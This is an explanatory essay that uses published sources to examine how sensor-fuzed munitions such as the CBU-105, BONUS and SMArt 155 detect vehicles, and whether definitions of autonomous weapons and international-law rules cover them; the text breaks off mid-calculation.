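# Sensor-fuzed munitions as a precedent for letting weapons select their own targets

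## What is a sensor-fuzed munition, and how does it pick a target?

A sensor-fuzed munition is a bomb or artillery shell that carries several smaller munitions, or submunitions, each with its own sensor and warhead. People choose an area and send the carrier there. The carrier opens over that area, and each submunition searches the ground below it for a few seconds and fires at a vehicle that fits a stored description. If nothing fits, it destroys itself. No person confirms the individual vehicle. Armed forces have held such weapons since the 1990s, and people debating autonomous weapons regularly cite them as evidence that states already accept a machine making the final choice, though the strength of that evidence depends largely on how much the machine chooses.

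### The problem of massed armour

The idea dates from the Cold War. In the 1970s, NATO planners expected Soviet armour to arrive in successive waves, and a single battalion on the front line might have faced as many as 120 tanks within half an hour, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. Defenders who had to aim a separate shot at each tank could not keep up. The US Air Force therefore wanted a weapon that would hit several armoured vehicles in one pass of an aircraft, both to offset the Warsaw Pact's numbers and to spare pilots repeated trips through enemy fire, according to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991), an audit of the programme for Congress.

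Ordinary cluster bombs covered wide areas but did poorly against tanks. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, explained why in *Technology Issues* (1987). A typical cluster bomb put one bomblet on every 20 square metres of ground, while the part of a tank's roof where a bomblet could do serious harm might measure one square metre. The chance of stopping any given tank was therefore roughly one in twenty. Adding more bomblets helped little, since most would land on the empty ground between vehicles. Sensors made it possible to use fewer, larger submunitions that each fire only when a vehicle is beneath them.

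The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, demonstrated a suitable warhead and a simple infrared sensor in its Assault Breaker programme, whose trials ended in 1981. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved when the finished bomb entered the Air Force's inventory in 1994, the date given in DARPA's *Sensor-Fuzed Weapon*.

### From release to strike

The American weapon is called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, and its basic version is the CBU-97. It is a single dispenser, about as long as a small car's wheelbase and weighing a little over 400 kilograms, that holds ten BLU-108 canisters. Each canister holds four "skeets", discs shaped roughly like ice-hockey pucks. One bomb thus delivers forty skeets, each of which searches for a target on its own.

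In a typical low-level attack, the pilot releases the dispenser about 90 metres above the ground, and a timer opens it roughly a second later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998) also describes a high-altitude attack, in which the pilot releases the dispenser above 4,500 metres and a proximity fuze opens it at about 450 metres. The ten canisters then hang under parachutes for about eight seconds in the low-level attack and twenty in the high-altitude one.

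In *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones (2021) describes what the canister does next. Some 30 metres up, it sheds its parachute and fires a small rocket motor, which stops its fall, spins it and makes it climb. It then releases its four skeets, which fly out over the target area, still spinning, while their sensors sweep the ground. When a sensor registers a valid target, the skeet's warhead detonates and drives a metal slug down into the top of the vehicle, where armour is thinnest. The slug seldom blows a tank apart. The Air Force's stated aim was a "mobility kill", which leaves the vehicle unable to move.

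A skeet that finds no target destroys itself eight seconds after launch, or earlier if it comes within about 15 metres of the ground. If it fails to explode, its battery runs down, which according to the manufacturer, Textron, leaves it inert within minutes of landing. Results in combat have not fully supported Textron's claims about how few skeets fail to explode.

The first skeets had only an infrared sensor, triggered by what GAO described as a vehicle's heat source, "such as an engine compartment". An improved version added a laser, which lets the skeet detect an object's height as well as its heat. The upgrade improved discrimination, but it also widened the range of things the skeet could hit. *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, a 1998 progress report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists better performance against cooler targets and a larger set of targets among the purposes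 of the new sensor. The Air Force redesigned the warhead at the same time to do more damage to unarmoured vehicles.

The CBU-105, the more common designation in recent writing, is a CBU-97 with a guidance kit on its tail. The kit corrects for wind, which can push a dispenser well off course when it falls from high altitude. About half of the dispensers with the kit should arrive within 26 metres of the aim point. The kit steers only the dispenser, before it opens, so it brings the weapon closer to the place a human chose but doesn't change how the skeets search for targets. Textron has since stopped production, as Jenzen-Jones notes, and the Air Force is gradually replacing its stock, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*.

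A submunition's footprint is the ground it can search before it fires or destroys itself. The published figures for the American bomb give the combined footprint of all forty skeets, which is about 150 by 365 metres (roughly 56,000 square metres) for the original version and 180 by 550 metres (roughly 100,000 square metres) for the improved one. If the individual footprints did not overlap, each skeet would cover about 1,400 square metres in the original version and 2,500 in the improved one.

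### Two shells: BONUS and SMArt 155

European manufacturers use the same principle in artillery shells. BAE Systems Bofors in Sweden and Nexter in France make BONUS, and a German joint venture of Diehl and Rheinmetall makes SMArt 155. Both shells fit standard 155-millimetre guns, and each carries two submunitions, few enough and heavy enough to fall outside the treaty ban on cluster munitions. A gun crew can fire BONUS at targets up to 35 kilometres away and SMArt 155 at targets up to 22 kilometres away.

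These munitions are still in service. Finland, France, Norway, Sweden and the United States hold BONUS, and Sweden has placed three orders since 2017, according to BAE Systems' announcement of the latest one. Germany, Greece, Switzerland and Australia have fielded SMArt 155, and its makers have produced more than 12,000 rounds, according to *SMArt 155* (2017), a brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which offered the shell to the US Army.

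BONUS and SMArt differ most in how they descend. A BONUS submunition has small wings instead of a parachute, and it falls and spins fast. A SMArt submunition descends more slowly under a parachute, a design Jenzen-Jones considers simpler but more sensitive to wind. The current BONUS combines infrared sensors with a laser that measures an object's profile. SMArt combines infrared with a short-range radar and a radiometer, which passively receives the natural radiation that objects give off at radar wavelengths. According to Wich, a Diehl product manager, in the presentation *Rocket Artillery in Future Scenarios, First Answer* (2007), SMArt starts searching 150 metres above the ground and covers up to 35,000 square metres.

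The public figures for BONUS are detailed enough to reconstruct how it searches. BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017) gives a rate of fall of 45 metres per second and a spin of 15 turns per second, so the submunition drops 3 metres with each turn. Its sensor points 30 degrees away from the axis of spin. As the submunition spins and falls, the spot the sensor scans traces an inward spiral on the ground.

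The widest circle is 200 metres across, so its area is π × 100², or about 31,400 square metres, close to the advertised footprint of 32,000. If the spin axis is vertical, a sensor at 30 degrees reaches 100 metres out from a height of about 173 metres. A fall from there at 45 metres per second lasts 3.8 seconds, which fits the figure of "less than four seconds" that Jenzen-Jones takes from the manufacturer. In that time the submunition makes fewer than sixty turns, and each sweep passes about 1.7 metres inside the one before. A tank is wider than that, so the sensor should cross it more than once.

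An area of 32,000 square metres is four or five football pitches, which is large compared with the burst of an ordinary shell but very small compared with a battlefield. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that weapons of this class can use fairly simple sensors because they search a small area, and that the small area also means they work best against vehicles bunched together. Such a sensor can do its job because somebody has already judged that there are tanks in these particular few fields, and it would be poor at finding tanks somewhere in a province.

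### The target profile

The stored description, or target profile, is the set of sensor readings that will cause the weapon to apply force. For example, BONUS Mk II, the version with the laser, uses it to measure an object's three-dimensional shape and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. Its infrared sensors measure the object's heat, and a reading outside the set limits also rules it out. The warhead fires only if shape and heat both match. This excludes a bonfire, which is hot enough but has the wrong shape, and a boulder of about the right size, which has no engine to heat it. SMArt 155 also needs its infrared and radar-band sensors to agree, according to Defense Update's *SMArt Sensor-Fuzed Amunition for 155mm guns*. The original American skeet had a single infrared sensor, so it could not check one kind of reading against another.

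Matching a vehicle's height, width and heat does not identify it as an enemy, because friendly vehicles can share these properties and some civilian vehicles come close. BAE Systems writes that BONUS can separate "combat-worthy targets from false targets", but that claim covers types of object, not whose they are or who is inside. Jenzen-Jones judges that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though newer models do better. Of the weapons Jenzen-Jones examined, only the latest Russian submunitions reportedly work with a system for identifying friendly forces. Not every designer wanted a narrow target profile. When the US Air Force evaluated the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, its standard target force included trucks as well as tanks.

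The process also involves less choice than the word "select" suggests. The submunition does not steer towards a target, and its sensor looks where its warhead points, so it only has to determine when to fire. It repeats one yes-or-no test as the sensor's spot moves across the ground, and fires the first time the test is met. Wich lists detection and firing on a single first pass among SMArt's characteristics, and BAE Systems describes BONUS as attacking as soon as it locates a threat. Neither account includes a step in which the submunition compares two vehicles and prefers the more valuable one. If two tanks in the same footprint both match, the submunition fires at the one its spiral reaches first, which depends on wind and on exactly where the shell opened.

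### What people fix and what the machine fixes

People choose where to attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes three ways to do this with the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which differ in who has seen the target. The pilot may find the vehicles with the aircraft's own sensors, a surveillance aircraft may tell the pilot where to go, or an outside sensor may pass the location directly to the weapon, so the pilot never needs to see the target. The third case is close to normal for the shells, since the crew fires at coordinates many kilometres away. People also choose when to attack, by releasing the bomb or firing the gun. The public descriptions of these three weapons mention no way to recall the submunitions afterwards.

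People also set the type of target, though usually not the same people who choose where to fire. Engineers set the target profile when they design or program the munition, perhaps years before it is used, and a commander who orders BONUS instead of an ordinary shell adopts that profile. The human role is therefore divided among someone who defined what counts as a target, someone who judged that such targets were in a certain place, and someone who fired. Each of them may have only part of the relevant information.

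The munition determines which object the warhead strikes, if any. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment described this as detection by an autonomous sensor "without human intervention". A submunition that finds no target still explodes. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead then forms its slug as designed and, if so, where the slug goes, but doesn't answer. A person who fires one of these weapons therefore decides that there will be explosions over a given area, but not whether any of them will be aimed at a vehicle.

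This division between the person's judgment and the sensor's holds only while the ground stays as the person judged it. If a lorry drives into the area the sensor searches while the shell is in flight, the sensor alone determines whether it is attacked, based on its shape and heat.

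## Is a sensor-fuzed munition an autonomous weapon?

Whether a sensor-fuzed munition counts as an autonomous weapon depends largely on whether the definition includes what the user knew before firing. Definitions based only on what happens after firing cover these munitions, because nobody approves the individual vehicle. US policy classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that somebody has already selected the group of vehicles to attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the policy, makes the fullest argument for this classification.

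### Scharre's scheme

In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre treats an attack as a loop of searching for a target, detecting it, deciding to engage it and engaging it. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person decides which targets to engage, even if the munition then steers itself. In a supervised autonomous system, the machine completes the whole loop while a person watches and can stop it. At least thirty countries use supervised systems, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets too fast for a crew to handle. In a fully autonomous system, the machine completes the loop and nobody can intervene.

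Read literally, this would make a skeet fully autonomous, since it searches, detects and fires, and no one can call it back. Scharre avoids that result by adding a principle: "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." Freedom here means how long and over how wide an area a weapon can search for targets on its own. Under this principle, a crude weapon with a great deal of freedom would still be autonomous, so simplicity alone doesn't exclude sensor-fuzed munitions.

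The principle rests on a comparison between two weapons that attack enemy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of at least 90 kilometres and a top speed above 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it spends about four and a half minutes in the air. It cannot circle, and a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can stay up for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres. Its user can send it to an area without knowing of any radar there, and it will attack one if it finds one. Scharre therefore classes HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous. The Harpy can stay in the air about 33 times as long as HARM, and the gap in search time is even wider, because HARM's four and a half minutes are its entire flight.

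Scharre argues that a weapon that can barely search is useless unless someone already knows where the target is, so whoever fires it must in practice have chosen the target. This doesn't hold for the Harpy, which can search for targets itself.

Mines fit the scheme awkwardly. A land mine can wait for years, but it stays in place and does not search for targets. The CAPTOR, a retired American sea mine, was moored to the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. The torpedo had a published range of 8,000 yards, or about 7.3 kilometres. Scharre considers the CAPTOR much closer to an autonomous weapon than an ordinary mine is, because its torpedo could chase a target over a wide area.

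Scharre writes that the Sensor Fuzed Weapon "defies categorization". Each of its skeets can search for only a few seconds, so the person who drops the bomb must know that a group of tanks will be in a particular place at a particular time. He likens the weapon to a salvo of forty homing munitions fired at one tight cluster of targets. That comparison puts it on the semi-autonomous side, though he never formally assigns it a class. He discusses only the American weapon, but the argument should apply at least as well to BONUS and SMArt 155, which release two submunitions per shell.

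| Weapon | Time it can search | Reach | Scharre's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes (whole flight) | 90 km or more of flight | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | Up to 500 km of flight | Fully autonomous |
| Land mine | Years, unless built to switch itself off | The spot where it lies | Unusual case |
| CAPTOR | As long as it stays active | About 7.3 km from its mooring | Unusual case, nearer to autonomous |
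| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Up to 8 seconds per skeet | 56,000–100,000 m² for all forty skeets | Unusual case, likened to homing munitions |
| BONUS | Under 4 seconds | 32,000 m² per submunition | None given |
| SMArt 155 | The last 150 metres of descent | Up to 35,000 m² per submunition | None given |

The figures for HARM and the Harpy are distances. The area each weapon can search also depends on how far its sensor reaches to either side. If the Harpy's sensor reached only one kilometre to each side, a 500-kilometre flight would cover about 1,000 square kilometres, or 10,000 times the larger footprint of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. On any plausible assumption about sensor range, sensor-fuzed munitions have far less freedom than the Harpy.

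### What if the user only suspects that tanks are there?

The weak point is the claim that the user "must" know about the tanks, because nothing in the bomb or shell enforces this. A gun crew can fire BONUS at a wood where someone saw tanks yesterday, or at a crossroads that tanks might be using, and the submunitions will work in the same way. A sensible commander avoids firing blind because it would probably waste the round.

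A Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers a small area, so using it blindly is wasteful, but a commander may still use it on a guess. Suppose that 100 tanks are scattered at random over 100 square kilometres. A weapon that covers a tenth of a square kilometre would have about one chance in ten of finding any of them, so blind attacks would waste about nine bombs out of ten. But a commander who thinks there is an even chance that a tank company is hiding in a particular wood may well consider an attack worthwhile.

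Cost is also a poor basis for a classification, because it changes. Scharre points out that a reusable drone can return if it finds nothing, so its user no longer needs to be sure of a target before launch. Cheaper submunitions would similarly weaken the incentive to be sure of one.

One of Scharre's own cases shows that the classes cannot be separated by whether the user knows a target is there. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy kept in service from 1982 to 1994, could fly a search pattern over the sea and attack a ship it found. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on it, told Scharre that he would have wanted to know something was there before firing, because missiles were expensive and scarce. If careful users of both the missile and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon insist on a known target, the difference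 between the two weapons must lie in what each could do if fired without one.

A pilot who fires forty ordinary homing missiles at forty tanks has chosen a tank for each missile, whereas one who drops a Sensor Fuzed Weapon has chosen only a group of tanks for its forty skeets. Nobody decides which tank each skeet will hit or whether two will hit the same one. A closer comparison is the tactic American pilots call "maddog", in which they launch an air-to-air missile with its radar off. The radar comes on later, and the missile homes in on the first target it detects. Scharre still counts that missile as a homing munition, so his semi-autonomous class includes weapons whose user may not have picked out the object they strike.

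A user who fires on suspicion has chosen only an area, a moment and a type of target. Scharre describes the Harpy's user in almost the same terms, as someone who decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area. Used this way, the sensor-fuzed munition does the same job as a Harpy on a much smaller scale. The scale still matters, because the munition can strike at most a few vehicles in a few fields, but the claim that a human selected the target means little in this case.

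### Short time or small area?

Scharre emphasizes time, and calls the period in which the Sensor Fuzed Weapon can search "minuscule". In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he explained that the longer the gap between a person's decision and the strike, the more can change. Civilians may arrive, friendly troops may enter the area, or the war may end. When the interviewer asked whether weapons that act quickly would be more widely accepted even if they had a vast array of permissible targets, Scharre replied that a weapon's freedom over where it operates and what it can target also matters.

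The small search area makes it possible for a person to judge what the weapon will find, and the short search keeps that judgment from going out of date. If a submunition hung over the same few fields for a week, the user's knowledge of what was in them would soon be outdated, and anyone who later drove through in a vehicle of the right shape and heat would be at risk. If it scanned 100 square kilometres in four seconds, there would be almost no time for anything to change, but no user could have checked so much ground beforehand.

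For sensor-fuzed munitions, though, the search is usually a small part of the delay, and most of the rest comes from the age of the information and the flight time of the shell. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 45 metres during BONUS's four-second search, which is well within a footprint 200 metres across. If a minute passes between the last sighting and the opening of the shell, the tank will have moved about 670 metres and left the footprint. The short search distinguishes these weapons from mines, but the small search area does more to justify comparing them with homing munitions, because it limits what the munition can hit if the information is wrong.

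A weapon's freedom also depends on which kinds of target it can attack. By Scharre's own measure, the sensor upgrade gave the skeet slightly more freedom by letting it attack more kinds of vehicle, although the skeet had no more time to search.

### The US definition and the "specific target group"

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), officially defines an autonomous weapon for the United States as one that needs nothing more from its operator after activation to select targets and attack them. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) lists the directive's examples of such a group, which include "a particular formation of enemy tanks".

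That example closely fits the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. If a pilot finds a column of tanks and drops the bomb on it, the pilot has selected the group, the skeets divide it up, and the weapon is semi-autonomous. Scharre's conclusion follows more directly from the directive than from his own argument, because under the directive a person selects the group. A shot at a suspected position is harder to classify, since the operator has no particular formation to select. The word "intended" probably still keeps the weapon semi-autonomous, because it refers to the weapon's purpose and not to each use.

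It is unclear how tightly the group must hold together. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones are then allowed to hunt for the individual tanks. Sensor-fuzed submunitions cannot follow tanks that have left the footprint, and they cannot check whether a vehicle still inside it ever belonged to the formation.

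The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, puts these weapons in a separate class, which he calls "two-stage fire-and-forget" munitions. A carrier flies to a concentrated group of targets that a person has selected, and each submunition then selects and engages one target in the group. Work names the CBU-105 as an example and reports that the Pentagon considers such weapons semi-autonomous. He is more candid than Scharre about the final step, writing that American forces "long ago gave weapons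 their proxy" to select targets at the end of an attack.

Work's class is also broader than Scharre's idea of freedom would suggest. It includes a version of the US Army's ATACMS missile, planned but never fielded, that would have released six tank-hunting submunitions up to 190 miles away. At that distance a formation might move a long way before the missile arrived, but the weapon would still qualify because a person had selected the formation at the start.

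Work considers a weapon autonomous if a person activates it and it then finds its own target. His examples include LOCAAS, an American loitering munition that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). He puts the best search area of a CBU-105 at 1,500 by 500 feet, so LOCAAS could search more than 2,000 times as much ground. The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but declined to field it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially if the search area or the mission grew. That decision suggests, more strongly than any definition could, that search area matters to the people who buy weapons.

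Scharre and Work agree closely with the directive, but their views are hardly independent of it, because Scharre led the drafting of the original policy and Work helped run the department that applies it.

### Definitions that cover the munition

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting convened by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses a broader definition. It covers any weapon that can select ("search for or detect, identify, track, select") and attack targets without human intervention. A submunition that detects a vehicle and fires at it meets this definition, no matter what the user knew about the vehicle, how large the footprint is, or how long the search lasts.

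Some participants at the meeting objected that the definition was too broad for regulation because it included weapons that states already regarded as lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not proposing to prohibit everything within the definition, and that it wanted to include existing weapons so that it could study which features kept them lawful. Its later proposals are consistent with that answer. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A sensor-fuzed munition could therefore be an autonomous weapon and still have a permitted use.

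Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford, spoke at the 2016 meeting in the session on sensor-fused munitions, missiles and loitering munitions. Roff had surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs from the five largest arms exporters, and gave most features a score of one or zero instead of arguing over "automatic" and "autonomous". A weapon that could find a target, match it to a stored description and fire on it scored one. Roff does not discuss sensor-fuzed munitions individually in the written summary, but by that rule they would also score one.

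Roff also suggested that current weapons might be better described as "detecting" targets than "selecting" them. That description suits a submunition that never compares two vehicles, but some anti-ship missiles identify several ships and rank them. If detection leads straight to firing, it still determines who gets hit.

Another of Roff's arguments counts against classifying munitions in isolation. Roff expected autonomous weapons to emerge mainly from combinations of existing systems, and the ICRC's account of the session gives the example of an unmanned platform that carries highly automated submunitions. If a drone searched a province for tanks and released skeets whenever it found some, the skeets would be the same as those in service today, but the whole system would be fully autonomous on Scharre's definition because no person would have chosen the group of tanks. The semi-autonomous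 label therefore applies to the combination of person, carrier and submunition, and may no longer apply if the submunition is put on another carrier.

The British non-profit organisation Article 36 avoids the word "autonomous" and asks how a weapon comes to apply force at a particular spot. In a 2019 paper for the organisation, Richard Moyes distinguishes force applied to a "where and when" from force applied to a "what". An ordinary artillery shell applies force to a "where and when", since a person judges that the target is at a certain place and sends the shell there. A weapon applies force to a "what" if its sensors determine the exact time and place of the strike and no person assesses their readings. Moyes lists sensor-fuzed anti-armour weapons in the "what" group, along with landmines, naval mines and missile defences.

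A sensor-fuzed shell uses both methods, one after the other. The gun crew sends the carrier to a chosen place at a chosen time, and the submunitions then search for objects that match a target profile. Moyes's approach handles this well because it treats the area and duration of the search as limits that people set and must control. It also handles the case of the suspected position. The munition stays in the same group whether or not the user knows that tanks are present, and the user's knowledge instead bears on whether the attack was responsible. Moyes adds that a commander has to understand everything the target profile would match. If a profile responds to the heat of any vehicle engine, it also matches civilian vehicles, and a commander who overlooks this cannot judge the likely harm.

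### The wording that states agreed in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that they still had no agreed definition as of March 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the states' group of governmental experts (GGE), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A system still fits that description if a person only sets the type of target in advance.

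In August 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed adding the word "specific" to the phrase "group of targets" in the draft. One delegation said in a meeting recorded by the United Nations that this might make the text more precise. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained the paragraph on 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report. Two points in that explanation bear on sensor-fuzed munitions. First, a system is judged by what it is capable of doing, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. Second, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system determines what to attack is not such a group and does not exclude the system from the definition.

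A state that owns these munitions could use the second point to argue that they fall outside the definition, because when a gun crew fires at a tank company a drone has just found, the crew has determined the group. The emphasis on capability works against that argument, because the same shell, fired at a wood on suspicion, will attack any vehicle there that matches its profile and has no way to limit its attack to one formation. The state could not reply that the shell was made for use against known formations, since the chair ruled out tests based on a weapon's purpose.

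The chair's explanation is therefore better read as including sensor-fuzed munitions. This reading is awkward, because if a weapon counts as autonomous whenever it could attack something outside the chosen group, the exception for specific groups would rarely cover munitions that recognise their targets only by type.

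## Why do weapons reviewers treat it as lawful, and does its combat record bear them out?

A state that wants to use a sensor-fuzed munition has to satisfy itself that the weapon is lawful, whether or not it counts as autonomous. The legal case is fairly strong when the user knows what is in the target area, because the munition can then hit little except its intended targets. The combat evidence is much more limited. It shows that these munitions destroy vehicles and that some fail to explode, but the figures from Iraq do not show how often they hit the wrong vehicle.

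### What reviewers have to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually begin with specific rules, which take several forms, as Backstrom and Henderson (2013) explain in *New capabilities in warfare*. Treaties ban all biological weapons but only those lasers designed to blind people permanently. Incendiary weapons are generally lawful, but aircraft may not drop them on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Reviewers then turn to general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target.

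Apart from the treaty on cluster munitions, no specific ban applies to sensor-fuzed munitions. They seldom raise an issue of unnecessary suffering either, because they attack vehicles and injure people in much the same way as other anti-tank weapons. The review therefore depends mainly on whether forces can direct the weapon at military targets, which varies with where they use it. They can do so against an armoured column in open country, which is a realistic use, so the weapon is likely to pass. Approval means that forces can use the weapon lawfully, perhaps under conditions, but it doesn't settle whether a particular attack beside a busy road would be lawful.

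States carry out these reviews themselves, and Article 36 does not oblige them to publish the results. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its army regulations also require legal reviews. Some states publish their review procedures, including Germany, Switzerland and Australia, which have all fielded SMArt 155, but the procedures don't show what the lawyers concluded about a given shell. Backstrom and Henderson note that a weapon's capabilities are often highly classified, so even the lawyers may struggle to get the facts. People who call these munitions "accepted" often mean only that states have fielded them and that no known legal objection stopped them.

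*Enhanced distinction*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not represent ICRC policy, asserts that BONUS and similar systems undergo "an extensive weapons review process", but does not identify any particular review. It also argues that countries that comply with the law will never field unreliable weapons of this kind.

The history of SADARM, an American artillery shell with two sensor-fuzed submunitions, complicates that argument. The US Army stopped buying SADARM in fiscal year 2000, largely because it was expensive and its submunitions were unreliable, according to Jenzen-Jones, and then fired it in Iraq in 2003. This shows that a weapon can reach combat with known defects, but not that the army broke the law, since an unreliable submunition may simply waste a shell.

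### Is the sensor a safeguard?

Backstrom and Henderson class sensor-fuzed munitions as "automated" weapons, following a 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, who listed them with automated sentry guns and certain anti-vehicle mines. They liken the munitions to beyond-visual-range weapons, which people already fire at targets they cannot see. The two main legal issues they identify are whether the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from civilian objects and how much incidental harm it will cause.

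Sensor-fuzed munitions seem fairly ordinary compared with a plain high-explosive shell. A gun crew firing such a shell at distant coordinates cannot see the target either, and the shell will burst regardless of what is there. Adding a sensor that prevents an attack unless it detects something like a tank seems to have only benefits. The blog post similarly argues that BONUS extends human control because it will not attack a vehicle missing from its target database.

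This argument works well close to the aim point, where the sensor protects some objects that an ordinary shell would have hit, but less well for the rest of the footprint. An ordinary shell does most of its damage near the burst, whereas a BONUS submunition can strike a vehicle 100 metres from the centre of its search. A civilian lorry that far away would probably survive a single ordinary shell, but the submunition may attack it if the lorry matches the target profile.

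Whether sensor-fuzed munitions make civilians safer also depends on how many ordinary shells they replace. Thomas Torrence and Noel Nicolle, two American artillery officers who used SADARM in 2003, reported that commanders asked for it against stationary vehicles in place of massed artillery. If two or three sensor-fuzed shells replace a barrage, nearby civilians may well be safer. Jenzen-Jones expects these munitions to cause less collateral damage than other types when forces use them with the same care, which seems plausible but is a judgment rather than a measurement.

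Even a submunition that hits the right vehicle can kill bystanders. The skeet's copper warhead has sixteen small indentations around its central dish, and each forms an extra projectile, which the designers intended to widen the lethal area against people and unarmoured vehicles near the main target. The sensor detects vehicles and cannot account for civilians nearby, so the user has to estimate incidental harm in advance for the whole footprint.

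Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers to learn how forces will use a weapon and then help write guidelines for it. For a sensor-fuzed munition, useful guidelines would limit the age of the targeting information and set the level of civilian traffic that rules out an attack. They make a related point about landmines, which cannot distinguish civilians from combatants when soldiers lay them where civilians often go. A munition that discriminates poorly may likewise be acceptable in an empty desert but not on a public road.

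Reviewers also need realistic tests. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report by a US defence and intelligence science task force, which found that automatic target recognition worked in laboratories but had not proved reliable on real data. Tests of discrimination would have to include objects the munition should not attack, such as civilian trucks and burning wrecks. If trucks are among the intended targets, as they were in the US Air Force's evaluation, hitting one does not measure how often the weapon would wrongly attack a civilian truck.

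### Does the duty to verify end at launch?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and that the law does not protect them. Customary law imposes the same duty, including on states outside the Protocol. With a homing missile, someone checks the target and then fires. A sensor-fuzed munition selects its final target only after the user has fired, and lawyers disagree about what this means for the duty.

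The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must judge the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make before activating it, covering the whole area and the full time it remains active, and allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration follow from this requirement, because nobody could make such a judgment about a weapon that roams widely for hours.

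Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this misreads the duty, which applies to the particular object that the weapon will hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not tell anyone whether the object under a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
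- deciding whether such an object is a lawful target
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the earlier steps concerned

If a weapon finds its own target, nobody can complete the fourth task at launch, because there is no particular object to confirm yet. The duty therefore continues until the weapon identifies one. Sari supports this with the Dragomir Milošević case, in which an international tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

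Sari concludes that the ICRC must either accept that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, which is not its position, or allow machines to perform part of the verification. Sari prefers the second, provided the machine can meet the legal standard. People must still do the verification themselves where this is feasible and they would do it more reliably, other things being equal.

Sari's two worked examples are the Harpy and the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets from images. A tank column attacked with a sensor-fuzed shell is harder to classify. Suppose a drone has shown a commander an enemy tank column on a road, and the commander has verified the column as a whole but not each vehicle. A few vehicles at the rear might be civilian lorries that joined it for safety.

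In the ICRC's view, the commander must be satisfied before firing that whatever the submunitions strike will be a military objective. This is manageable because the submunitions search a small area for a short time. The difficulty is vehicles that nobody has checked. The commander can inspect them, move the aim point away from them or rely on the sensor to reject them, but relying on the sensor requires good knowledge of how it responds to lorries.

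Sari first considers whether the commander has chosen a specific group of targets, a choice the states' draft text treats as human selection. If the commander has checked every vehicle in the footprint, verification can be complete before launch, and it doesn't matter which tank each submunition hits because all of them are lawful targets. This suggests that Sari's objection to early verification does not hold when the group is small, closed and fully checked.

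The lorries are a reason to reconsider the question. Those vehicles have not been fully verified as targets when the shell is fired, and since nobody can recall the submunitions, only their sensors can complete the check. The sensors do this indirectly, by treating shape and heat as signs of a tank. The Harpy's task is easier because the radar emission it detects is what makes the object a target. Sari considers identification less direct when a weapon relies on substitute features, as the SPICE-250 does. A sensor-fuzed submunition shares that weakness, but it fires as soon as it finds a match, so it never has to keep track of a chosen vehicle.

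Some invented figures show how much depends on the commander's knowledge. Suppose a submunition fires at 90 per cent of the tanks its sensor crosses and at 20 per cent of the civilian lorries. If 95 per cent of the vehicles in the footprint are tanks, the chance that a matching vehicle is a tank is

(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 99 per cent.

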